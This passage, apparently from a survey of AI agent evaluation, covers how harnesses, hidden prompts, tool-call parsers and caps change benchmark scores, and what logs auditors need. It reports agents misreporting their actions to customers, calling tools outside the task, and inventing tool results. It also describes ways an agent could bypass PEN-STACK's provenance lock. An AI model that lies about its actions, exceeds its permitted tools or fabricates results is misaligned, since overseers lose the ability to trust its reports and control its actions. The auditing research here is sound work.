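Harder tests still use the harness. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses it for 100 tasks modelled on the work of senior engineers. A patch must work and pass code-quality checks to count as a "tasteful" solution. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%, averaging 76 steps per task, while GPT-6 Astra scores 36.8%, averaging 35. If a step is a turn, these averages do not show which model took more actions, because either could have put several commands in one turn. An auditor would have to count the commands in the trajectories.

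### The break between versions 1 and 2

SWE-bench warns that results from mini-SWE-agent 1.x and 2.x are "not necessarily comparable". Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses native tool calling, in which the model's interface returns each call as structured data. A model that often made formatting mistakes in version 1 may do better in version 2 without being any better at fixing bugs. A model may also do worse if the software serving it misses some of its calls.

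Version 2 also accepts several calls in one response. In the source code that Wanzai Manong quotes, the default mode rejects a response with no tool call, a call to any tool other than bash, or a call without a readable command. It doesn't limit the number of calls, and it passes every valid one on to be run. The text mode, kept for models without native tool calling, still requires exactly one block. Wanzai Manong says this stricter limit is meant to reduce formatting errors, because extracting commands from text is more fragile. On that account, making runs easier to audit is only a side effect of the limit.

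If an exception stops a version 2 batch partway through, the remaining calls stay in the record with a return code of −1 and a note that they did not run. A failed command does not raise an exception, so the batch continues. If the agent in the billing example had sent its three commands as a batch, the tests would still have run on the old code, but the failed edit would have had its own return code of 2.

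Scripts that assume one call per turn can miss calls in these runs. The documentation for *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a collection of saved mini-SWE-agent runs, includes a sample script that counts the model's messages, labels the total "Tool calls", and prints only the first call in each message. For a turn with three calls, the script would count one and omit the other two from the listing, even though the saved file contains all three.

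The temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token, also changed. In version 1, SWE-bench set it to 0.0 for every model that supported the setting, which makes repeated runs more alike. In version 2, the team leaves it unset, so each vendor's default applies, and those defaults may differ. If a model scores three points higher in version 2, the gain could come from the call format, the option to batch, the temperature or chance. Separating these would require running the same model with one setting changed at a time.

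An evaluator who reports a mini-SWE-agent result should state the mode as well as the version. EvalScope, an evaluation library with its own copy of the setup, offers a text mode and native tool calls, and uses native calls by default. An evaluator can get one call per turn by choosing the text mode, or by turning off parallel native calls where the vendor allows it. The evaluator would also have to reject blocks that join several commands to get one command per turn, which neither version of the harness does.

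## Same model, different harness: hidden prompts in model comparisons

A shared harness such as mini-SWE-agent sends every model the same prompt and tools, but the vendor's server, or a program between the harness and the model, may add text, tools and settings that the evaluator cannot see. If these additions change a model's behaviour and the comparison does not report them, the change is a hidden prompt effect, which readers are likely to attribute to the model. The one-call rule can stop models from batching tool calls to different degrees, but it leaves most other differences in place.

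### What the evaluator may not see

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $s_t$ is the state of the run, and $c$ is the function that turns that state into the text the model reads. A saved trajectory usually holds something close to the history $h_t$, which is part of $s_t$. It often says little about $c$. Two models can therefore have identical saved histories and have read different texts.

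The table lists five things that can differ this way. The second column contains reasoning about what the rule does, not measurements.

| What can differ | What the one-call rule does |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions added by the vendor or harness | Leaves them, apart from overriding any advice to batch |
| The chat template | Leaves it, apart from how it lays out several results from one turn |
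| Defaults and prompts that encourage batches | Removes their effect on calls per turn if software enforces the rule, and reduces it if only a prompt states the rule |
| Extra tools that come with the harness | Leaves them |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Leaves them |

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the coding harnesses mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the system prompt and tool definitions sent at each step came to 829 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,025 in OpenCode and 16,581 in Claude Code.

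Even a short prompt can change the look of what a model builds. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, adds a system prompt that includes a directive to make interfaces look modern and premium. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, recovered this prompt and gave it to Claude models building a web application in Claude Code from a fixed specification. Ratings of the application's appearance rose from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5, but its features worked no better. A one-paragraph paraphrase of the directive improved the appearance just as much. Someone comparing screenshots from the two products could easily have attributed the difference to the models. Mehta did not assign the conditions at random, and a language model gave the ratings, though a person verified each one.

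A chat template turns a list of messages into a single text, with markers for who wrote what. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, to compare each model's own template with packing the whole conversation into one user message. Three Qwen models scored about 6 to 8% higher on multi-turn tasks with their own template, although both formats contained the same information. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added another 2 to 5% for models that reason before answering. An auditor who reads the trajectory as a list of messages cannot see which template the server used.

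Liu and colleagues also added a few instructions for multi-turn conversations to BFCL's default system prompt. Both models they tested improved substantially, and Qwen3-4B's gain was at least as large as those usually credited to reinforcement learning. A developer who trained a model and also reworded its prompt could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for that of the training. Qwen3-4B is a small model that started at 22.7% on these tasks, so the same instructions may help a stronger model much less.

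Claude models batch tool calls by default, making several in one turn. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a setting that turns batching off, but Google's guide lists no such setting, so an evaluator comparing models from all three vendors needs to cap the number of calls per turn in the harness.

Harnesses also bring their own tools, and some evaluators report which ones they left on. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents organise scattered information, lists them in an appendix. In LangChain's Deep Agents, the evaluators disabled the built-in file, shell, planning and subagent tools, leaving only five operations on records. OpenAI's Codex CLI kept its native command and file-editing tools. The two setups are not equal, but readers can take the difference into account. Web access can matter even more. Liu and Han found that agents in their early runs had fetched the official fix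 from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they discarded those runs and blocked the network.

None of the three harnesses that Liu and Han tested sends sampling settings, so these can differ between vendors too. Reasoning effort can also differ. When Mehta raised Claude Opus 4.7 from "High" to "xHigh" effort, the number of runs in which every feature worked at the first attempt rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. Limiting calls per turn would not make models with different effort settings comparable.

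### Large gaps between harnesses

Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which the same model scored very differently in two harnesses. Several come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project that also lists faulty τ-bench tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Change of harness | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL's standard harness to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
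| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's harness | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automated changes to the harness | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent to the leaderboard's generalist agent | 68% to 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 Medium | SWE-agent to the leaderboard's generalist agent | 46% to 12% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in the standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about twice that by moving to Claude Code. Adding a single search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

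From such cases, Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. Let $B(M,H)$ be the score of model $M$ in harness $H$. They split its variance into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\text{model} \times \text{harness})$$

The first part is the variance between models after averaging over harnesses, and the second is the variance between harnesses after averaging over models. The third, the interaction, captures harnesses that help some models more than others. They claim that the sum of the second and third parts is larger than the first. This counts the interaction as a harness effect, although it depends just as much on the model. The leaderboard cases are also not a fair sample, because people who improve a harness are more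 likely to publish a large gain than a small one.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a preregistered experiment instead. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of them to five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each. The first harness was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

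Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, with 28 points between its best and worst harness on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. Among the Claude models, the strongest had the largest gap on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

The 28-point gap has causes besides the structure of the harness. The ReAct loop, which did worst here, kept its original web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. A provider-side software defect also stopped about a fifth of Opus's attempts in those two harnesses. The gap is 28 points if these attempts are excluded and 14 if they count as wrong answers. The search tool used each vendor's search service where one existed, so two models in the same harness could enter the same query and get different pages.

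In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) controlled more of these settings. Four open-weight models handled 156 cases in a simulated bank, once in each of five harnesses. All ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and no reasoning mode. A program scored the runs from the executed tool calls and the messages sent. A case counted as correct if the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done.

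| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in one response, after automatic lookups | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| One tool call per step | 84.6% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| One call per step, policy available only by search | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| One call per step, long customer history | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
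| One call per step, with a reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.3% |

The Qwen model ranked first of the four when a second copy of it reviewed its actions and messages, and last when it had to search for the bank's policy. But the confidence intervals of models with adjacent ranks overlap, and the test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07. Huyut therefore treats the changes in rank as a warning about using a single harness, not as a precise ordering.

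The first two rows roughly compare batches with single calls. The models scored the same or up to 3.9 points higher when they returned all their actions together. They broke no rules about order, such as checking identity before disclosing information, in either harness. But the first harness also ran the identity, account and screening checks before the model started, so the harnesses differed in more than the number of calls.

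The earlier experiment with Thinker, the τ-bench shop agent, comes closer to isolating the one-call rule, but the small gains it found from allowing several calls per round could be due to chance. None of these experiments runs many models with and without the rule while changing nothing else, which would be necessary to find out how much of a gap between models comes from batching.

Huyut's results also give auditors a reason to read the tool calls and not just the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent told the customer in 26% of the violations that it had not taken the action it had just executed.

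### Small gaps between coding harnesses

Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness alters results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as rerunning without changes.

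Four of the models also attempted the 447 easier tasks. Eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code's preamble was 20 times as long in the GLM-5.3-Flash measurement. Adding a lot of text therefore need not change the score much.

The exceptions did not favour one harness. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The lower scores coincided with responses that reached the output length limit, and OpenCode does not continue such responses. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for another.

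Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even larger difference in token use. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. Both took a similar number of turns, so the difference was mostly in tokens per turn.

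The factor of 40 may be too high. Goose's figures for one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, come to about 13,000 tokens per task and just over 700 per turn. That is very few for an agent that must resend its instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a single total that the harness reports, and they say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. Liu and Han's smaller cost ratios are based on separate counts of cached input, new input and output.

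### What could reconcile the results

Chance explains some of the disagreement. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points across ten runs of the same setup. They also calculate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Some published gains from harness changes are smaller than that and come from single runs.

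Some harnesses differ more than others. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let a model read files, edit them and run commands, so a capable model can do much the same work in each. Huyut's search harness took the policy out of the prompt, and violations were more common when the search missed the relevant section (17.1%) than when it found it (10.3%). A poor connection to the benchmark can have an even larger effect. In one experiment that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

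Averaging across models can hide harness effects that go in opposite directions. Across all four of Huyut's models, the best and worst harnesses were 4.8 points apart, but for the Qwen model alone the gap was 11.5 points.

The choice of models matters too. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, which Liu and Han also cite, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable strength, so these results don't necessarily contradict it. When models are close in strength, even a modest harness effect can exceed the differences between them.

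Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. An evaluator can fix one harness and disclose it, or test every model in several harnesses and report how the ranking changes. The SWE-bench team's fixed configuration is an example of the first design, and its ranking holds only for that configuration. Similarly, a ranking obtained under the one-call rule may not hold when models can batch tool calls.

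### EnvOS and the calls beneath one action

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built tests in which information changes while an agent is working. For instance, a clinic's location might change after the agent reads it but before the agent books. They ran Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, and their records show how much can happen within what looks like one action per step.

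At each step, the harness started a new copy of the program and gave it the text of the current web page, a list of things to click, the agent's earlier actions and the path to a screenshot. The prompt told the model to read the screenshot first and then reply with one JSON object for one browser action. The program added its own system prompt and tool definitions, which Kadu and colleagues did not archive. Within a step, the model could call the program's tools several times before it replied.

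The two main models used this freedom very differently in the 82 runs of the earlier clinic experiments. A few of those runs used a third model.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,148 | 1,267 |
| Steps with more than one tool call | 17 | 912 |
| Steps with no tool call | 3 | 237 |
| Calls to read a file | 1,156 | 3,683 |
| Calls to other tools | 6 | 1,591 |
| Steps in which the model read the screenshot | 1,145 | 1,027 |

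This is about 1.0 calls per step for Opus and 4.2 for Sonnet. Many of Sonnet's calls had nothing to do with booking an appointment, including 812 to `ListAgents` and 315 to `ScheduleWakeup`. Sonnet also made 38 calls to a tool named `navigate`, but in this setup `navigate` was a type of browser action that the model was supposed to write in its JSON reply.

Kadu and colleagues had set the program to approve only file reads automatically and had blocked 25 other tools by name, but not `ListAgents` or `ScheduleWakeup`. The archive has the name of every call but results only for file reads, so an auditor cannot tell whether the program ran or refused the other calls, or what text, if any, the model got back. This makes a policy such as "the agent must not use tools outside the task" what Nian and colleagues call undecidable from the record. The model ran under a restricted account that could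 read only the screenshot folder, which limits the harm the calls could have done.

An auditor who counted browser actions would find at most one per step for both models. Applying the one-call rule to the program's own tools would have prevented several calls in one step, but Sonnet could still have called `ListAgents` on one turn and `ScheduleWakeup` on the next. To prevent these calls entirely, the evaluator would have to remove the tools. Auditing them would require saving every result and the full text sent to the model.

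These gaps in the record make the scores harder to interpret. In a later experiment, the agent had to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed without notice. Opus approved the right amount in all ten cases and Sonnet in one. The difference may well come from the models, since Opus looked up the policy again in every case and Sonnet in only one. But across all the insurance runs, Sonnet made 338 calls to tools other than the file reader, against 21 for Opus, and on 80 of its 297 steps there was no confirmation that it had read the screenshot. Nobody knows whether the program's hidden instructions contributed to this behavior.

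Showing the current policy on the approval page, a small change to the interface, nearly closed the gap, and Sonnet got nine of the ten cases right. That gain was significant in its own preregistered test, but not after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all twelve tests in the paper. In the clinic task, Opus also depended on what the page showed. It succeeded in none of 16 cases without a reminder, 2 with a reminder and a link to the source, and 15 when the page showed the new location.

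Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received each screenshot inside the request and had no tools, so there were no hidden calls. It approved the right amount in five of the ten insurance cases with the policy display and in none without it. Because the vendor, the program and the way screenshots were delivered all changed together, Kadu and colleagues do not attribute its lower scores to the model.

### TimeMachine-bench and unequal burdens

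Evaluators can disclose everything about a shared protocol and still put some models at a disadvantage. Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026), in *TimeMachine-bench*, tested 11 models on repairing Python projects that had stopped working after updates to the libraries they use. All the models ran in the same ReAct harness with the same ten tools. For each of the $N = 100$ projects, the score depends on the result $R_i$, the number of model responses $L_i$ and the number of test runs $T_i$:

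$$\text{pass@1}(n,m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[R_i = \text{success},\; L_i \le n,\; T_i \le m\right]$$

The main results allow 100 responses and 10 test runs.

Most models could write their reasoning and a tool call in one response. The Llama models had to reason in one response and call the tool in the next, so they got at most 50 tool results within the 100-response limit. Fujii and colleagues could have avoided this by having the Llama models write their reasoning into an argument of the tool call, but they wanted as few model-specific settings as possible. They also argue that the number of responses is a better guide to how much computation is used.

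The handicap probably matters little with a limit of 100 responses, because most models' scores levelled off after about 50 responses. It matters more under tighter limits. With 20 responses, a Llama model would have received at most ten tool results, while another model could have received nearly twice as many. Llama 4 Maverick solved 76% of the projects and Llama 3.3 solved 52%, but a comparison of how quickly they did so would partly measure the message format.

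The shared file editor replaces a range of lines, and GPT-5 often misjudged whether the range included the last line, which left duplicate lines in the code. GPT-5 solved 91% of the projects, about the same as Qwen3-Coder's 90%, but scored 54.2% for making only necessary edits, against 70.1% for Qwen3-Coder. An editor that worked differently might not have exposed GPT-5's mistake.

The one-call rule can create a similar handicap if the budget counts turns. A model that usually makes four calls per turn may need up to four times as many turns under the rule, while a model that already makes one call per turn needs no extra turns. An evaluator can reduce the handicap by setting the budget in tool calls, or by reporting success against both turns and calls.

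## When the interface loses tool calls: the Qwen parser experiment

With native tool calling, a harness runs only the calls that a parser finds in the model's text. If the parser finds none, the harness receives an ordinary reply with an empty list of calls, just as it would if the model had not called a tool. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) measured how missed calls affect benchmark scores and training by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the software around it.

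### From raw output to score

To define a lost call, let $Y$ be the model's raw output and $P(Y)$ the calls that the parser returns. Let $C(Y)$ be 1 if a separate check finds an attempted call in the text. The interface hides an attempt when

$$C(Y) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y) = \varnothing$$

Benchmarks normally record $P(Y)$ or its consequences, and not $Y$ itself. Suppose the kettle-buying agent asks for the price at shop A:

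| Stage | The call works | The parser misses the call | The model makes no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | A call in the expected format | A call in another format | Ordinary text |
| Parsed calls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed calls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool result | 40 | None | None |
| Error reported | None | None | None |

The last two columns differ only in the first row, so an auditor without the raw output cannot tell a lost call from a decision not to act.

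Most of the experiments run Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open-weight coding models, on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. vLLM's developer guide, *Tool Calling*, recommends the Hermes parser for Qwen2.5 models. According to its source code, *hermes tool parser*, the parser first looks for a tag that opens a tool call. If the tag is missing, it returns an empty list of calls and passes on the whole output as the model's message. Qwen2.5-Coder tends to write its calls as JSON in an ordinary code block, without the tag.

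The fault lies in the pairing of model, template and parser, not in the parser itself. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 stored responses and found none in which the parser had missed a call it was designed to accept. vLLM's advice covers Qwen2.5 models in general, and Wang and Sang acknowledge that it is no guarantee for the Coder versions. A developer had already reported the mismatch in January 2026.

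### Replacing the template and the parser

Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100 single requests and 100 multi-turn conversations from the function-calling benchmark BFCL. They then switched to a chat template and parser made for the Coder models, keeping the weights, cases, sampling settings and scorer the same. The official score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on the single requests and from 0.00 to 0.19 on the conversations.

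To find out which component was responsible, they tested all four combinations and counted the cases in which the parser found a call in the first response:

| | Standard template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Coder parser | 0 of 200 | 196 of 200 |

The worked examples in the Coder template put tool calls inside a pair of tags that the Coder parser looks for and the Hermes parser does not. With the standard template, the model did not write those tags, so the Coder parser found no calls. A developer who tried the Coder template and the Coder parser separately would have seen no improvement either time, and might have concluded that the model could not call tools.

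In the raw outputs from the standard template with Hermes, 166 of the 200 first responses contained a JSON call to one of the available tools. Wang and Sang also wrote a simple program, with no access to the correct answers, to extract JSON calls from the 100 stored responses to single requests. It recovered 97, and 92 of them passed the official check, so the model had written correct calls even though the run scored zero.

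This kind of replay doesn't work for a whole conversation. If the first call had run, the model would have seen its result and might have written something different on the next turn. Stored outputs can show that a call was lost, but not how the run would have continued.

### Restored calls without a detected gain

The same replacement had a large effect on the number of calls in τ-bench's 115 shop tasks:

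| | Standard template and Hermes | Coder template and parser |
|---|---|---|
| Executed calls | 0 | 636 |
| Tasks with at least one executed call | 0 | 103 |
| Responses with an apparent call that the parser missed | 789 | 6 |
| Tasks solved | 7 | 10 |

The difference in solved tasks could easily be due to chance. Only three tasks had different outcomes, all in favour of the new setup, and the exact test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. Wang and Sang used a small Llama model as the simulated customer, so neither score is comparable with published τ-bench results.

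An agent that executes no calls cannot change the database, so the seven successes must be tasks whose correct outcome leaves it unchanged. A reader who saw only the final score of 6% would probably blame a weak model. BFCL scores the calls themselves, so it exposes a broken interface more clearly.

Wang and Sang also tested whether lost calls affect training. They trained two copies of the 7B model by reinforcement learning for 150 steps on a coding task with one tool, which runs the model's program against tests. The two runs differed only in the parser used by verl, the training framework. verl parses tool calls itself, so fixing the parser on the vLLM server would not have changed training.

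With the Hermes parser, 8,689 outputs contained what looked like a call, but only 10 calls ran, compared with 16,844 with the repaired parser. The copy trained with the repaired parser did no better on 542 held-out problems. Both copies started at 430 solved. The copy trained with Hermes ended at 430 and the copy trained with the repaired parser at 427, a difference of −0.55 percentage points (95% interval −1.79 to 0.72). In this evaluation, the software ran the model's code automatically and reported the test results. Wang and Sang later added an evaluation in which the model had to call the tool itself. Both trained copies solved 248 problems, and the untrained model solved 239.

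These results do not show that working tools are useless for training, because the experiment had one random seed, one model size and a short training run that adjusted only a small set of added weights. The reward also depended on the final program, so a model could earn it with a correct first draft and no tool calls. Average rewards were similar, ranging from 0.15 to 0.47 with Hermes and from 0.17 to 0.44 with the repaired parser, so a developer watching only the reward would have had little reason to suspect that the tool was almost never running. verl's standard metrics would not have helped much either, because the one with "tool_calls" in its name measures elapsed seconds.

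### Other reasons for a zero

Larger Qwen2.5-Coder models lost more calls. On 100 coding problems, the server reported no calls for any of the five models, so they would tie in a ranking by reported calls. An automatic search of the unparsed outputs found apparent calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 outputs, from the smallest model to the largest. Human labels agreed with the search on 36 of 40 flagged outputs, so the largest model's count may be closer to 72. With Qwen3 models, whose format matches Hermes, the search found at most two missed calls per 100. The Qwen3 models differ in family as well as format, so this comparison doesn't prove that the format alone was responsible.

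The smallest Coder model had a different problem, which a better parser could not have fixed. When Wang and Sang gave it a prompt that required tool use, a more tolerant parser recovered 52 calls from 100 outputs, but none named the testing tool. The model was "calling" the function that the problem had asked it to write. The stricter prompt also cut the number of solved problems from 31 to 15, so a more forceful instruction is a poor first response to missing calls.

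Sometimes the model never runs. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) tested small models with Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama refused every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3. After its retries failed, the harness saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. An analyst who counted tool calls in the saved messages would have scored these models at 0%. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, every response from Gemma-3-4B contained a valid call, although the model often stopped responding after the first.

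The refusal came from Ollama's settings, because another serving program, llama.cpp, ran the same Phi-3 and Gemma-3 weights with the same request. By default, vLLM refused requests with tools, while a fourth program, SGLang, accepted them but returned calls as plain text. Describing tools in the prompt does not help every model, since for Llama-3.2 it produced a lower rate of valid calls than native tool calling did. The results are imprecise because each model had only eight runs, and they may change with later versions of Ollama.

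### Hiding a call and preventing one

A parser acts on text that the model has already written, but software can also intervene earlier and stop the model from writing certain calls. Wang and Sang distinguish these two effects because a call hidden by the interface can be recovered from the raw output, while even a complete log won't contain a call that a constraint prevented.

Their example of prevention uses Llama-3.1-8B on the same 100 coding problems. Like the smallest Qwen model, it often tried to call the function it was supposed to write. They tried several remedies:

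| Setup | Wrong-tool calls | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| Short tool description | 23 | 49 |
| Longer description with an explicit warning | 22 | 49 |
| Instruction to reason before calling | 59 | 24 |
| Official chat template | 22 | 44 |
| Official template with strict decoding | 0 | 61 |

Strict decoding blocks tokens that would break the tool's schema while the model is generating a call. By default, vLLM lets the model write freely and extracts calls afterwards, but a developer can turn on strict decoding by setting `strict` to true. Adding strict decoding to the official template raised the number of problems in which the tool ran from 73 to 97. It also increased passes by 17, a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the paper's 27 tests.

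Strict decoding made the agent more useful but removed evidence of when it would have chosen the wrong tool. An auditor who read only the strict run would find no wrong-tool calls and might conclude that the model understood the tool's purpose. To find out how often the model would choose the wrong tool, the auditor would need to run it again without the constraint. A log should therefore record which constraints were active.

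Constraints can also cause new failures. Tang and Zheng required their models to produce a valid call on every turn. All nine local models did this in eight out of eight single-step trials, but in longer runs the weaker ones could not stop. One reached 869 turns before the researchers ended the run. vLLM's `strict` setting is less restrictive because the model can still answer without a call.

### Calls beyond a one-call cap

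A one-call cap in the harness hides extra calls, as Wang and Sang's training run shows. A grammar that allows only one call prevents them. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of settings, gives 1 as the default maximum number of parallel calls and Hermes as the default format. A developer who changes neither setting gets both the cap and the parser that failed with Qwen2.5-Coder.

In the run with the repaired parser, 40 outputs contained more than one call, for a total of 108 calls. verl ran only the first call in each output and dropped the other 68, which is exactly the difference between the 16,912 calls that the parser accepted and the 16,844 that ran.

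Only about 0.2% of outputs with an accepted call were affected, so the cap probably made little difference in this experiment. The task had a single tool, and the model rarely wrote several calls. An agent that usually makes four calls per turn would lose three quarters of them under the same cap.

The missing calls can matter a lot to an auditor. Suppose the kettle-buying agent requests price checks at both shops and an order from shop B in one response, and the cap allows only the first price check to run. If the agent then checks shop B's price and places the order on separate turns, the log of executed calls looks the same as if the agent had compared prices from the start. Only the first raw output shows that it tried to order from shop B before seeing either price.

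A cap guarantees that at most one call runs per turn, but not that the model writes at most one. The cap is enough if the aim is to give the agent each result before its next action takes effect. If the policy instead limits how many calls the model writes, a log of executed calls leaves compliance undecidable, in Nian and colleagues' terms.

vLLM's own one-call setting has the same effect. Its name, `parallel_tool_calls`, matches OpenAI's, but the code in vLLM's *tool calls utils* simply keeps the first parsed call and discards the rest. With the Hermes parser, the message text includes only what came before the first call. The later calls therefore appear nowhere in the response, and a harness that saves every response in full will still miss them. When Hermes finds no call at all, by contrast, the harness at least receives the original text.

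The setting also fails to protect a valid first call from a faulty second one. When vLLM sends a response all at once, the Hermes parser reads every tagged call before the filter keeps the first. If any call contains malformed JSON, the parser returns an empty list. The server logs an error, but the harness receives a turn with no calls, even if the first was correct.

Refusing the whole response is easier to notice than losing some of its tool calls. In one of Wang and Sang's Llama runs, the model wrote several calls and vLLM returned the error "This model only supports single tool-calls at once". The error made the violation visible, but the agent failed the task as a result. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent avoids this by letting the model try again.

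### What a log must keep

Different events can look identical in a log that leaves out a stage between the model and the score. The pairs in the second column show why an auditor needs each item.

| What to keep | What an auditor could otherwise confuse |
|---|---|
| Every request and any error | A refused request and a model that made no call |
| The complete raw output | A call that the parser missed and no attempt |
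| Every parsed call | A single call and several calls reduced to one by a cap |
| Every executed call | A call that ran and one that the harness dropped |
| Every result returned to the model | An empty result and a result that never arrived |
| Versions and settings of the model, template, parser and harness | A change in the model and a change in the interface |

The log also needs identifiers that connect these stages. Wang and Sang could match every executed call to its result, but their records of parsed calls had no such identifier, so they could check only that each trajectory had as many outputs with an accepted call as executed calls. The totals agree, but an identifier for each parsed call would show exactly which calls the cap had dropped.

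Raw output must be complete to be reliable. In the coding tests, Wang and Sang stored at most 4,000 characters per response, and 18 of the largest model's 100 first outputs reached that limit. The analysis missed any call after the cutoff. They kept full outputs in the later training experiment.

People can miss a call even with the text in front of them. One annotator overlooked 11 because each came after a block of Python code, which the annotator took for the final answer. An automatic search for call-like text would help, but its results depend on how it defines a call. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, uses the raw output to classify failures as empty responses, text without a readable call, or wrong calls. "Text without a readable call" still depends on the benchmark's parsers, so it could include a real attempt at a call in a format they don't recognize.

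A model should not invent a tool result, even if the parser lost its call. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), two models had no executed calls on tasks that required tools, yet some of their answers attributed plausible values to a tool. The parser may have lost calls from one of them, Mistral-7B, so the benchmark's leaderboard excludes that run. Whether or not calls were lost, the values were ungrounded because no tool had returned anything. An auditor could use the raw output only to help decide whether the model had tried to call a tool.

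Evaluators can catch some of these problems before a run. Wang and Sang provide a 98-line script that sends a simple request and checks that the expected call comes back with the right name and readable arguments. It then repeats the request with a setting that forces a call. If only the forced request works, the server can return calls, and the evaluator should read the raw output of the first request before blaming the model. A setup that passes may still lose calls on harder tasks. Wang and Sang's measurements come from one version of vLLM, so an evaluator should repeat the check after changing the model, template, parser or server.

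## PEN-STACK: checking every reported number against a tool result

A log that holds every tool result lets a program compare an agent's answer with what the tools returned. Numbers are the easiest part of an answer to compare. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a set of software tools for planning changes to a genome, builds on this by requiring every quantity in a plan to come from a tool. It puts this rule into code, whereas τ-bench's similar ban on invented information is an instruction in a prompt.

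### How a number gets into a plan

PEN-STACK gives an agent 22 tools. Each returns an object that holds a value, its source, its uncertainty and a flag for requests outside the tool's range. If a tool cannot supply a quantity, it returns a "known-unknown" instead of a number. The planning tool copies its numbers from these objects, so the plan cannot contain a number that no tool returned.

The software also locks each object so that a later step can't silently rewrite a value's source or clear a warning. Ali and colleagues tried four ways around the lock, and the software blocked them all. Two further tests showed that code running in the same process can bypass the lock, and that the web interface sends plain data that any client can edit. Ali and colleagues therefore advise against running the library in the same sandbox as an agent that can execute code. An agent with a command line could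 defeat most number checks more simply by printing the number, much as the agent in the Collatz run printed its own conclusion.

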